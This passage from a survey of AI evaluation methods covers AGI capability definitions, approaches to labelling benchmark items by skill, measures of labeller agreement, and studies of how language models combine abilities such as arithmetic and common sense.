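With p = 1, the total is the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. Smaller values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. With p = 0.5, GPT-5's published scores give about 49%, and as p approaches 0, the total falls to zero because of the single zero for storage. The rationale is that, in people, an extreme deficiency in one domain usually causes serious difficulty overall.

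*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition has a clear comparison group but doesn't specify whether a system has to do things unprompted or only when asked.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws broadly on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, not on CHC alone. It lists ten cognitive faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which direct behaviour towards a goal, for example by planning or holding back an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites, which combine several basic faculties. A test of a composite faculty could reveal that a model fails to use memory and reasoning together, even if it passes separate tests of each.

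Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with people on each of ten faculties. Testers give the system a range of private tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. The resulting profile has ten percentages and no overall score, so a low rank in learning stays visible even if the system ranks high in reasoning. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary systems and have not yet published profiles of real ones.

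They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. Few people would score above the median on all ten. If people's scores on the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities are correlated, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in 11 would qualify.

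The two AGI schemes also differ over workarounds. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it achieves rather than how, and would test it together with its built-in tools. They concede that this can spoil a test, since a system that looks up historical events online demonstrates search rather than memory. *A Definition of AGI* tests narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. If a model reads its notes from last week before each conversation and recalls things as well as people do, Burnell and colleagues could credit it with memory, whereas Reynolds regards this kind of external retrieval as faking persistence.

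### Three layers in the Fudan taxonomy

Fang and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, wanted to show how abilities depend on one another. They collected candidates from psychology textbooks and handbooks, and ten research assistants searched 50 years of research for definitions and tests. They dropped abilities that a language model has no way to show, such as fine motor control. They added moral reasoning and cultural competence because people use models in situations that call for them. The result was 91 subskills in 14 domains:

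| Layer | Domains |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception; attention; memory |
| Constructed | Language meaning; language use in context; reasoning; emotion; theory of mind |
| Integrative | Metacognition; social reasoning and interaction; planning and decision-making; creativity; cultural competence; moral reasoning |

Two criteria determined each domain's layer. The first was the age at which the ability appears in people. Researchers can measure attention and memory in infants, for example, while performance on difficult planning problems keeps improving into early adulthood. The second was functional support, where one ability supplies something that another builds on. Theory of mind supports moral reasoning, for instance, because judging whether an action was wrong often requires working out what the person believed and intended. If the criteria pointed to different layers, functional support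 counted for more.

Two abilities appearing in the same task was not enough to count as support. However, Fang and colleagues have not tested these dependencies in models.

They also say that the domains are not mutually exclusive. Their definition of theory of mind includes inferring other people's emotions, and their definition of emotion includes recognising and interpreting emotions. A question about why a friend seems upset could therefore belong to both. They used the domains to sort 15,934 papers, and overlap is no great problem for that because a paper can have several labels. But it would make separate scores for the two domains harder to interpret.

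### Do human categories fit language models?

The case for borrowing from psychology is partly practical. People are the only known example of general intelligence, as *A Definition of AGI* points out, and psychologists have spent over a century working out how to test them. Like other lists written in advance, theirs can include abilities that no benchmark tests yet. But human research has not led designers to a single list, even for familiar abilities:

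| Scheme | Memory | Planning | Understanding other minds | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 abilities | One ability | One ability | One ability, with social interaction | Not an ability |
| ADeLe | No scale | No scale | One scale | No scale for a model's speed |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Three of ten domains | Part of reasoning | Part of reasoning | One of ten domains |
| Burnell and colleagues | One faculty, separate from learning | Part of executive functions | Part of social cognition | Measured separately |
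| Fang and colleagues | One primitive domain | One domain, with decision-making | Theory of mind, and partly social reasoning | No domain |

Some of these differences reflect doubts about whether certain human abilities are useful categories for AI. ADeLe's designers find "working memory" and "processing speed" uninformative for AI. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed matters to users but exclude it from the ten faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

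A deeper objection is that psychologists derived the categories from humans. The OECD chapter argues that CHC may group two quite different abilities simply because they are correlated in humans, and may separate similar abilities because different parts of the human brain handle them. Models need not have the same correlations. For example, the imitation models in FLASK's tests wrote readably but often got answers wrong. An examiner used to human essays could easily have taken their good prose as a sign of good reasoning.

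The usual order of difficulty may not carry over to models either. Fang and colleagues use the term "ability inversion" for cases where a model does well on tasks people find advanced but is unreliable on ones they find elementary. Research from 2024 found that models made mistakes in counting and simple symbol manipulation, and did worse when the rules of a familiar task changed. Even if those specific failures have since been fixed, they show why evaluators need to test a model's elementary skills directly. A person who can do calculus can almost certainly count, but the same can't be assumed of a model.

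The OECD chapter concludes that human tests can't serve directly as measures of AI abilities, although parts of them are worth adapting. This poses a problem for *A Definition of AGI*, which adapts its tests from those psychologists give to people. Its defence is that it tests many narrow abilities separately and doesn't assume that a model with the difficult ones also has the simple ones. The benefit shows in long-term storage, where both models scored zero regardless of their performance on harder material.

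The ADeLe Team sees two problems with repeating on models the statistical analysis that produced CHC. The population of models changes every few months, and an ability that all models have or all lack produces no differences to analyse. The team prefers to choose the categories in advance and judge them by how well they predict success on new tasks.

Burnell and colleagues reply that their scheme is a starting point. They expect some human faculties to prove irrelevant to AI, and systems to have abilities with no human counterpart. They already include one ability that people lack, the direct perception of text, since people can take in writing only through sight, touch or another sense. They also argue that a system well below people on any faculty would fail at some things most people can do. Human categories are therefore a reasonable choice for judging whether a system is as general as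 a person, even if its abilities are organised quite differently inside. But they acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

Fang and colleagues treat inversion as a reason to keep the human order, because an inversion is visible only if we already expect some abilities to come before others. Their layers provide that expected order. This is a good reason to use the layers as a source of questions, but it doesn't show that memory supports language understanding in a model as it does in a person. Researchers could test that by training a model to remember more of what it has read, then checking whether its understanding of long documents improves more than its arithmetic.

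## How does a test question get its label?

MMLU's subjects came with the sources of its questions, while FLASK and ADeLe had a model read each item and apply written definitions. Other labellers read a worked solution or a critique of a model's answer, and one recent method labels a whole benchmark at once. What the labeller looks at can change the label. Take this arithmetic problem:

*A café sells tea for £2 and coffee for £3. One morning it sells 40 drinks for £96. How many of them are coffees?*

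The answer is 16, and there are at least two good ways to find it. One solver uses algebra, writing t + c = 40 and 2t + 3c = 96 and eliminating t. Another supposes that all 40 drinks were tea, which would bring in £80. Replacing a tea with a coffee adds £1, so the extra £16 must come from 16 coffees.

### Labels from existing data

The easiest label to use is one the question already has. If the café problem comes from a textbook chapter on simultaneous equations, the benchmark's builder can copy the chapter title without reading the problem. Someone who knows the field probably chose that label, but it records where the question came from. The textbook's author may have wanted readers to practise a method that a solver doesn't have to use. The same problem might appear under logic in a puzzle book or under business in a course for shop managers.

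Items from different sources rarely share a set of headings, so researchers can train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Mo and colleagues did this for CDT's cognition, domain and task tags. They first had GPT-4o label about 49,000 instructions from seven public datasets. They then trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to reproduce those labels, one copy for each kind of tag.

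They tested the classifiers on 1,000 held-out instructions, using GPT-4o's labels as the answer key. A classifier that copies one of GPT-4o's mistakes is therefore marked correct. The test measures how well a small model can replace GPT-4o, which matters when there are hundreds of thousands of items to label, but not whether GPT-4o's labels are right. A classifier can also learn the wrong cues. If most of the training examples about shops and prices came from business courses, it might label the café problem "business". It can never assign a category that is missing from its list.

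### Labels from the prompt

A model can also label an instruction. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, gave ChatGPT only the user's instruction and no list of labels to choose from, so it made up its own, known as open tags. It returned tags for the instruction's main intentions, with a short explanation of each. For "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy", the tags were "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health". These are a task, a constraint on the answer and a subject, but all three go into the same flat list.

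ChatGPT might label the café problem "math word problem" and "money calculation". These are fair descriptions, but they don't help much in working out why a model got the answer wrong.

The prompt can ask for more specific labels. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to name two to four skills for each of 9,523 items from five benchmarks. The prompt bans general labels such as "mathematical reasoning" and asks for phrases of five to ten words that combine a mental process with a topic and would fit fewer than 100 items in a test of 10,000. The café problem might then get "solving simultaneous linear equations from price totals". This label is more informative, but it is also a guess about how the problem is solved, because a model that starts from 40 teas never solves an equation.

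The prompt to GPT-4o-mini included the question and the names of its benchmark and subtask (the benchmark's own subdivision), so those names may have influenced the labels. One of Arda and colleagues' checks is consistent with this. They estimated each model's mastery of each skill and compared it with the model's accuracy on new items for that skill. The correlation averaged 0.35 after they controlled for the model's overall accuracy, but only 0.02 when they controlled instead for its accuracy on each of 38 subtasks. The new skill labels therefore added almost nothing to the benchmarks' existing headings for predicting a model's results.

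### Labels from a response

In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) argue that it is often hard to see which skills a question needs until someone solves it. They had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, most of which include images. Each step could use only one skill, and GPT-4o had to give that skill several names, from general to specific, such as "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". The researchers then grouped all the items that share a skill into a "skill slice" and measured models' accuracy on it.

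If GPT-4o solved the café problem by starting from 40 teas, the labels would include multiplication and subtraction but no algebra. They would be accurate for that solution, but they would then apply to every model that took the test, including models that wrote equations.

Moayeri and colleagues compared their method with asking GPT-4o directly to list the skills. On 1,195 items, the solutions gave an average of 9.98 skills per item and the direct request gave 6.32. Some of the difference probably comes from the naming rule. The whole collection has about 3.4 skill names for every step, so ten names may stand for far fewer than ten operations. When asked directly, GPT-4o answered the question instead of listing skills for about 4% of the items. The direct request is cheaper, though, because a list is shorter than a solution.

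A solution with mistakes can still produce accurate skill labels. In one sample solution, GPT-4o misread two notes on a musical stave but still listed the right skills for the question. Other models checked the labels and rated them about equally relevant whether or not GPT-4o had answered the item correctly. Misreading a note doesn't change the method, but a model that chooses the wrong method will list the skills for that method instead. Moayeri and colleagues warn that their labels may be less accurate on harder benchmarks.

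*SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from critiques of models' answers. In one example, a user wants a ten-day family trip to cities in Eastern Europe, described in a tone that will appeal to teenagers. Programs first check requirements such as word counts, because judge models are unreliable at counting. A critic model then comments on two other models' answers. Next, a model breaks the critique into short statements with three parts, such as "Model A", "failed to" and "identify cities in Eastern Europe". *SkillVerse* groups the third parts by similarity. A model's score for a group is the share of statements about that model in the group that record success.

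*Trust by Design* (Okamoto, Erol and Matlin, 2026) uses a similar critic, which also sees the reference solution. The critic lists the skills an answer demonstrated, the skills missing from it, and how much each one mattered.

Suppose a model starts the café problem from 40 teas, works out 96 − 80 as 14, and answers 14. A critic might record success at setting up the problem and failure at subtraction. If another model replies with just "16", the same critic might record only success at word problems. These labels help explain failures, but they depend on which models took the test. If no model fails at a skill, critics may never mention it, even though every item requires it.

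### Labels for a whole benchmark

Sometimes only the total scores are available. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) presents Topaz, a model router (software that sends each task to a suitable model). Topaz uses public leaderboards to estimate what each model is good at. Gemini 3 Flash reads a benchmark's name, its description and up to five sample items, then divides a total weight of 1 among eight skills: mathematics, logic, coding, tool use, factual knowledge, writing, following instructions and summarising. The prompt encourages it to give most skills a weight of zero.

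A model's score for a skill is a weighted average over the benchmarks:

C = Σ(S × w)/Σw

S is the model's score on a benchmark divided by the best score among the models compared, and w is the skill's weight in that benchmark.

Suppose there are only two benchmarks. The first is 0.7 mathematics and 0.3 logic, and the second is 0.2 mathematics and 0.8 writing. A model with S = 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second gets

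(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2)/(0.7 + 0.2) = 0.81

for mathematics. It may have done badly on the second benchmark only because it writes badly, but its mathematics score falls anyway. The formula has no way to assign the failure to one skill, because it never uses the results on individual items.

Okamoto and colleagues score five models on summarising, but none of their ten benchmarks mainly tests it, so the scores must come from benchmarks where summarising is at most part of the task. Their case study, a customer-support system, shows how the router chooses models but doesn't test whether the weights are right.

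### Why the sources disagree

The café problem could correctly be labeled "simultaneous equations", "money calculation" or "subtraction". A chapter title reflects what the author wanted to teach. The prompt doesn't specify a method, and a response shows one method, along with any errors the solver made.

Arda and colleagues measured how much an item's labels change when the solution is included. They used the same model and prompt to label 2,470 mathematics and science items twice, once from the question alone and once with the reference solution added. The overlap between the two sets of labels, calculated as the number of words in both divided by the number in either, was 0.37. Two runs from the question alone had an overlap of 0.73, so most of the change came from the solution and not from random variation in wording.

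It is less clear whether the solution improved the labels. A second model compared the two sets of labels for 600 items, twice each, with the order reversed the second time. It chose the same set both times on 357 items, and 49.6% of those choices favored the labels that drew on the solution. That share was 61% on the science items and 41% on the mathematics items. The difference might arise because a graduate science question can give little hint of the method that solves it, while a mathematics question often makes the method fairly obvious.

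One remedy would be to label several independent solutions and record which skills they share, since a single solution doesn't show which of its skills the problem requires. In the café problem, eliminating t means doubling the first equation to get 80 and subtracting that from 96. The solver who starts from 40 teas does the same arithmetic. Both solutions therefore need multiplication and subtraction, but only the first needs the ability to set up equations.

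### From loose tags to a fixed list or tree

Language models produce a great many labels when they can make up their own. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, asked a model to name one skill for each of 7,500 mathematics questions and got about 5,000 different names. GPT-4o-mini produced 13,276 names for the 9,523 items in *SkillEval*. Most of these categories would contain too few questions to measure anything, so researchers merge them.

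Lu and colleagues cut down ChatGPT's tags in stages:

| Step | Tags left |
|---|---|
| Raw tags from 17 datasets | More than 100,000 |
| Drop tags that occur fewer than 20 times | 8,541 |
| Ignore capitals, punctuation and word endings | 7,157 |
| Merge tags with similar meanings | 6,587 |

They also combined tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". The first step, which discards tags rather than merging them, removed more than 90% of the names. Many were probably odd wordings of common tags, but this step would also remove tags for truly rare demands.

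Merging by meaning relies on embeddings. Phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a program can group them without analyzing the questions they describe. This works well for near-synonyms. Tian and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of tasks were, and their ratings matched about nine in ten of the program's groupings. That figure leaves out ratings in the middle of the scale, which were more than a third of the total and presumably the hardest cases.

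A group can include items that have little to do with its name. *SkillEval* has a group of 451 items called "Quadratic Formula", but one of them gives ranges for a and b and asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a, which doesn't require the quadratic formula. A developer who sees a low score in this group could easily look for the wrong kind of training data.

Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tags to Trees*, add a step that can catch such errors. They consider *#InsTag*'s tags too coarse, so they train their own tagger to pick out narrow concepts. A program groups the tags by their embeddings. A language model then names a topic for each group, removes duplicate topics, moves misplaced tags to a better group, and renames the topics to fit the revised groups. The topics become the input for the next round, so the tree grows from narrow concepts such as "matrix decomposition" up to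 broader ones such as "linear algebra".

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) work from the top down in *EvalTree*. They describe the ability that each item needs, split the whole benchmark into groups with similar descriptions, and keep splitting those groups until every branch ends in a single item. The finer groups can show large differences in accuracy. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that require trigonometry.

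A tree still leaves open which level to report. If a model is good at basic operations but bad at abstract algebra, calling algebra as a whole a weakness would be misleading. *EvalTree* therefore reports a broad group as weak only if all its reasonably large subgroups are weak too. Otherwise it searches further down the tree.

Predictive accuracy doesn't determine how many skill groups to use either. Arda and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 groups, and the number hardly affected how well they could predict whether a model would answer a new item correctly (the AUROC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721). Choosing the best model for each item worked slightly better with more groups, with accuracy rising from 64.0% to 67.6%. They chose 100 groups, largely because people can read and compare that many. Even with 100, 36% of the groups had fewer than ten items.

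*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects to trees that rely only on similar wording, including those of *EvalTree* and *SkillVerse*. At each branch of its own tree, a language model proposes several ways to divide the items, based on the questions and reference answers. *TIDE* then uses five models' scores to compare the proposals, favouring the division in which each model's results are most consistent within a group and the differences between models are largest.

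Chen and colleagues built trees from half of the items in each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other half. For each model, they ranked the weak groups by severity in both halves. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.70 for every model and benchmark, while for *EvalTree* it ranged from −0.87 to 1. So *TIDE*'s categories were better at finding weaknesses that recurred in new items. However, these categories depend on the five models they chose, and another five might produce a different tree.

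Small groups of questions also remain a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two models from earlier in 2026, were one point apart on MMLU-Pro overall, but they scored 77.8% and 88.9% in the contract law group. Those percentages would fit a group of nine questions, in which case the two models differed by one answer.

### How well do labellers agree?

Percentages can make labellers look more consistent than they are, because some of their agreement may be due to chance, as with FLASK's readability scores. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

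κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Suppose two people sort 100 items into "knowledge" and "reasoning", and each calls 90 of them knowledge. By chance, both would choose knowledge 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and reasoning 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. If they actually agree on 86 items, then

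κ = (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

Kappa is so low because both people chose knowledge for most items and rarely agreed on which ones were reasoning. They must both have chosen knowledge for 83 items and reasoning for 3. When one called an item reasoning, the other agreed only three times in ten. If each had used the two categories equally often, 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

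Kappa also depends on the list of categories. Mo and colleagues merged similar domains, such as business and marketing, because the overlap made labels ambiguous. Labellers who agreed before such a merger will still agree after it, so the percentage agreement cannot fall, but kappa can, because the merger also raises the agreement expected by chance.

The papers measured quite different things:

| Source | Comparison | Result |
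|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Trained classifiers with GPT-4o's labels | 93.1% (cognition), 81.2% (domain), 80.9% (task) |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4 judging whether all of an instruction's tags are correct | 96.1% accepted |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4 judging whether a tag keeps its meaning across instructions | 86.6% accepted |
| Moayeri and colleagues | Three models judging whether a skill is relevant | 94.1% accepted |
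| Moayeri and colleagues | People judging whether a skill is relevant | 95.7% accepted |
| Arda and colleagues | Three people judging whether an item needs a skill | 83.6% accepted by majority; kappa 0.715 |
| Tian and colleagues | Two critic models on the same answers | Correlation of 0.65 |

Arda and colleagues' kappa of 0.715 is good evidence that people can judge such labels consistently. If each annotator accepted about 84% of the labels, any two of them agreed on about 92%. The acceptance rate is lower than the others in the table, but this doesn't mean the labels are worse, because annotators judged whether a skill was necessary for an item, which is stricter than whether it was relevant. They also saw revised names for the skill groups, so the rate might have been lower with the original names.

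Lu and colleagues' human check is harder to interpret. Three people judged 40 cases, and the majority accepted every one. The reported kappa between that majority and GPT-4 is 0.92 for whether the tags are correct and 0.75 for whether their meaning stays the same. But kappa can't be above zero if one side accepts everything, because chance agreement then equals actual agreement. So the reported values probably include a separate test in which Lu and colleagues deliberately swapped in wrong tags or mismatched instructions. That test is more useful, because it shows that people and GPT-4 both caught most of these errors.

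Two labellers can also use different words for the same thing. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate ChatGPT's tags and scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's tags that were right with the share of ChatGPT's tags that it found. F1 was 31.8% when the wording had to match exactly and 73.4% when a similar meaning was enough.

Most of these checks test whether a label is acceptable, as FLASK's did, not whether any labels are missing. If the only label on the café problem were "subtraction", nearly everyone would accept it. Moayeri and colleagues argue that wrong labels are worse than missing ones, because a skill's score stays accurate as long as the omissions are random. They may well not be. If a labeller mentions subtraction only when the numbers are awkward, the questions labelled "subtraction" will be harder than most questions that involve it, and every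 model will seem worse at subtraction than it is.

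## What if one task needs several abilities?

An online supermarket sells long-life milk for £1.50, yoghurt for £3, mozzarella for £4 and ham for £6. How much do 20 items cost if they all have to keep at room temperature? The answer is £30, because only the milk will keep. A model that chooses yoghurt makes a common-sense error, while one that chooses milk but multiplies badly makes an arithmetic error. A benchmark that records only right and wrong answers scores both errors the same.

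FLASK avoids some of this by scoring each item on three skills, but most benchmarks record one result per item. Researchers have responded by testing combinations of abilities, disabling parts of a model to see which benchmark scores drop, and estimating many abilities at once from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Independent demands or a weakest link?

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks that need only ability A and 60% of tasks that need only ability B. If the two demands are independent, it should succeed on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of tasks that need both. If the model always manages A on the tasks where it manages B, the weaker ability decides the outcome, and it should succeed on 60%.

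The choice of rule affects what a developer should work on:

| | Independent demands | Weaker ability decides |
|---|---|---|
| Joint success now | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| After raising A from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After raising B from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The choice of rule also affects how to read a failure. If A and B are independent, the model is expected to fail 46 of 100 joint tasks, and in 6 of those it manages B but not A. Under the other rule, it is expected to fail 40, and it lacks B in all of them.

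The two predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. With 100 joint tasks, the standard error of the score is about 5 points, nearly as large as the gap between 54% and 60%. The gap grows when a task needs more abilities. For five abilities at 90% each, the predictions are 59% and 90%.

Both rules also assume that the model does each part of a joint task as well as it does that part alone. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) list this assumption and independence as conditions for multiplying. If the assumption holds, the joint rate in this example must lie between 50% and 60%. A score below 50% would mean that combining the parts makes them harder.

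### CrossEval's seven pairs

In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce CrossEval, which tests seven abilities singly and in pairs. The abilities are English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long context (working with very long texts) and Spanish. Seven abilities allow 21 pairs, and the researchers chose seven that were common in real user requests:

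- coding and reasoning
- image recognition and reasoning
- tool use and coding
- tool use and reasoning
- long context and coding
- Spanish and reasoning
- Spanish and image recognition

A model needs both tool use and reasoning to say how Tokyo's total rainfall has trended over the past ten years, because it has to look up the figures and then analyse them.

CrossEval has 1,400 prompts, 100 for each ability and each pair. Annotators picked a type of task from a hierarchy and wrote a prompt for it. In every set, 10% of the prompts are easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. The researchers collected three answers to each prompt, and two experts rated each answer from 1 to 5, which produced 8,400 ratings. These ratings served as examples for the judge model, GPT-4o, which scored the 17 models under test. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.697. Zhong and colleagues then converted the averages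 to a scale from 1 to 100.

They counted a pair of abilities for a model only if its two single-ability scores differed by more than 3 points, so that one ability was clearly weaker. That left 58 pair scores. By their count, 38 were lower than both single-ability scores, and the other 20 lay between the two but closer to the weaker one.

So the weaker ability is a better guide to a pair's score than the stronger one, but most pairs scored below even the weaker ability. Some of that shortfall may come from the prompts, because most pairs use different prompts from the single abilities, and these may be harder. Spanish and reasoning is an exception, since its prompts are translations of the reasoning prompts. Reasoning was the weaker ability in 15 of the 17 models, and across all 17 the published scores on this pair average only 1.6 points below the reasoning scores, which is close to what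 a weakest-link rule predicts.

The results for long context combined with coding look quite different. All 17 models scored lower on this pair than on their weaker ability, by an average of 8.9 points. Llama 3.1 405B scored about 69 on each ability and 54.6 on the pair. The count of 58 excludes this result because neither ability was weaker. The scores are low either because combining the two abilities is hard or because the prompts for this pair are hard.

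The scores are also average ratings, not success rates, so they don't show whether 0.54 or 0.6 is the better prediction. A 3-point difference is not firm evidence that one ability is weaker, either. If ratings within a set typically vary by one point on the five-point scale, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points on the converted scale.

An experiment with prompts further supports the weakest-link rule. The researchers refined instructions meant to improve one ability at a time in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Haiku was weaker at image recognition than at reasoning. Instructions for image recognition raised its image recognition score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and its score on tasks needing both rose by 4.6. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered its image recognition score by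 1.0, and its score on tasks needing both fell by 3.5. Across both models, one ability rose while the other fell in ten cases, and in nine of them the score on tasks needing both moved in the same direction as the weaker ability.

### When a model has both abilities and still fails

The supermarket question allows a stricter test because the same problem also exists in two separate parts. It comes from *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose questions each combine a common-sense choice with one step of arithmetic. The researchers asked for the choice alone, for the arithmetic with the choice already made, and for the whole. These are percentages of 180 questions, with the product added:

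| | Common sense alone | Arithmetic alone | Product | Both parts right separately | Whole question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.4 | 95.6 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

Multiplying a model's accuracies on the two parts predicts almost exactly how often it gets both right separately. It predicts accuracy on the whole question badly, and the weakest-link rule does even worse. Across the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues analyse in detail, about three-quarters of the failures on whole questions came from models that could do both parts. People showed no such drop in accuracy when the parts were combined.

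The drop nearly disappeared on two older benchmarks that each use only one type of step. On Bamboogle, which chains two facts, models got both parts right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52% of the time. On MultiArith, which chains two sums, the gap was under one percentage point. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that questions mixing different types of step are rare in training data.

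Models can struggle to combine steps even when the steps are of the same type. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) linked pairs of grade-school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Most models scored below the product of their accuracies on the two problems separately, and small models fell furthest short. Many solved the first problem and then made a mistake on the second.

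Models that reason at length before answering may lose less accuracy when a task combines several steps. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined problems whose steps it could solve, while the reasoning model o4-mini failed 18%. However, the reasoning models tested on AgentCoMa did no better than the others. In September 2026, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* still reported a composition gap in 33–48% of families of mathematics problems, depending on the model, or 24–37% after removing cases explained by grading and formatting errors.

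A model may fail an item that needs two abilities even when it has both, which is a problem for any method that attributes each failure to a missing ability.

### Disabling one ability at a time

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, look inside the model instead. They try to find the parameters behind one ability, disable them, and see which benchmark scores fall. Their ten abilities draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory:

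- analogical reasoning
- common-sense and causal reasoning
- recall of details from a supplied text
- deductive reasoning
- inductive reasoning
- recall of stored knowledge
- quantitative reasoning
- understanding relationships between people or things
- spatial and geometrical reasoning
- temporal reasoning

For each ability, a language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a copy of the model under study on one set of questions to obtain gradients, which show how much a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. They multiplied each gradient by its parameter and used the absolute value as the parameter's importance for that ability. They then set the most important 1.024% of parameters to zero in the original model.

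They zeroed parameters only in the MLP layers, which process the information at each position in a text. They left the attention layers, which carry information between positions, intact because zeroing parameters throughout the model did too much damage. Zeroing the parameters for text recall in only the MLP layers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 77.3% to 73.5%, while zeroing them in all layers lowered it to 10.2% and made the model's answers incoherent.

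The ability impact score measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing disappears:

Impact = (P − Pₐ)/(P − P₀)

P is the original score, Pₐ the score after the removal, and P₀ the score from guessing. If a model falls from 85% to 79% on a test with four options per question, the impact is 6/60 = 0.1. A negative impact means the model improved.

Kim and colleagues profiled ten benchmarks. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B do not fit the benchmarks' names or reputations:

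| Benchmark | Ability one would expect | Its impact and rank among the ten | Greatest impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060, joint sixth | Stored knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019, fifth | Common sense and temporal reasoning, 0.033 each |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 0.026, joint last | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068, second | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 |

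Disabling stored knowledge slightly raised the LogiQA score. Kim and colleagues think outside knowledge can lead a model to plausible answers that do not follow from the text. But an impact of −0.0098 on a four-option test is a gain of at most 0.7 percentage points, which is weak evidence for that explanation.

The size of the impact scores is also uncertain. Applying the paper's formula to its reported accuracies on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, gives an impact of 0.33 for text recall, but the paper's table lists 0.088. For GSM8K, the formula gives 0.049 and the table lists 0.072.

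### Do parameters belong to one ability?

The method works only if the parameters it removes mainly support the ability in question. Ten reviewers matched the questions to the intended abilities 92.2% of the time, which supports the choice of questions but not the choice of parameters. All ten sets consist of short multiple-choice texts, so some of the parameters that matter for "spatial reasoning" may support reading or choosing between options. Kim and colleagues accept some overlap between abilities, as in human intelligence, and consider this overlap useful for showing which combinations of abilities raise a benchmark score.

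On MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, each of the ten removals had an impact between 0.092 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues conclude that programming needs a broad range of skills, but general damage to the model would produce much the same pattern. Two tests that the paper doesn't report would help separate these explanations. One is to zero an equal number of randomly chosen parameters, and the other is to check whether removing the "quantitative" parameters hurts quantitative questions more than spatial ones.

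Some evidence suggests that different abilities can occupy different parts of a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Alazraki and colleagues found only 3% overlap between the neurons (small processing units) most relevant to AgentCoMa's common-sense questions and those most relevant to its arithmetic questions. The neurons most relevant to the combined questions had a 39% overlap with the arithmetic neurons but only 3% with the common-sense ones, though those questions require both abilities.

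That result also limits what a benchmark profile can show, because disabling parameters reveals what one model relies on, which may differ from what the task requires. If a model didn't use common sense on a benchmark, the benchmark would seem not to require it. Kim and colleagues found broadly similar profiles in three models, but all three had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Estimating every ability together

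Evaluators can sometimes use benchmark items to separate a model's abilities without access to its parameters. Suppose some items need algebra, some need geometry and some need both. If a model passes the algebra items but fails the other two kinds, geometry is the likely weakness. If every item needed both, no calculation could identify which ability was weak.

Zhang and colleagues use this principle to estimate 35 mathematical abilities, 22 of them areas of knowledge and 13 cognitive processes such as breaking down a problem. They start with a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each ability. An entry is 1 if the item requires the ability and 0 if it doesn't. A language model filled in the table, and experts checked a random 10% of it. Latent factor methods don't use such a table and work only from scores.

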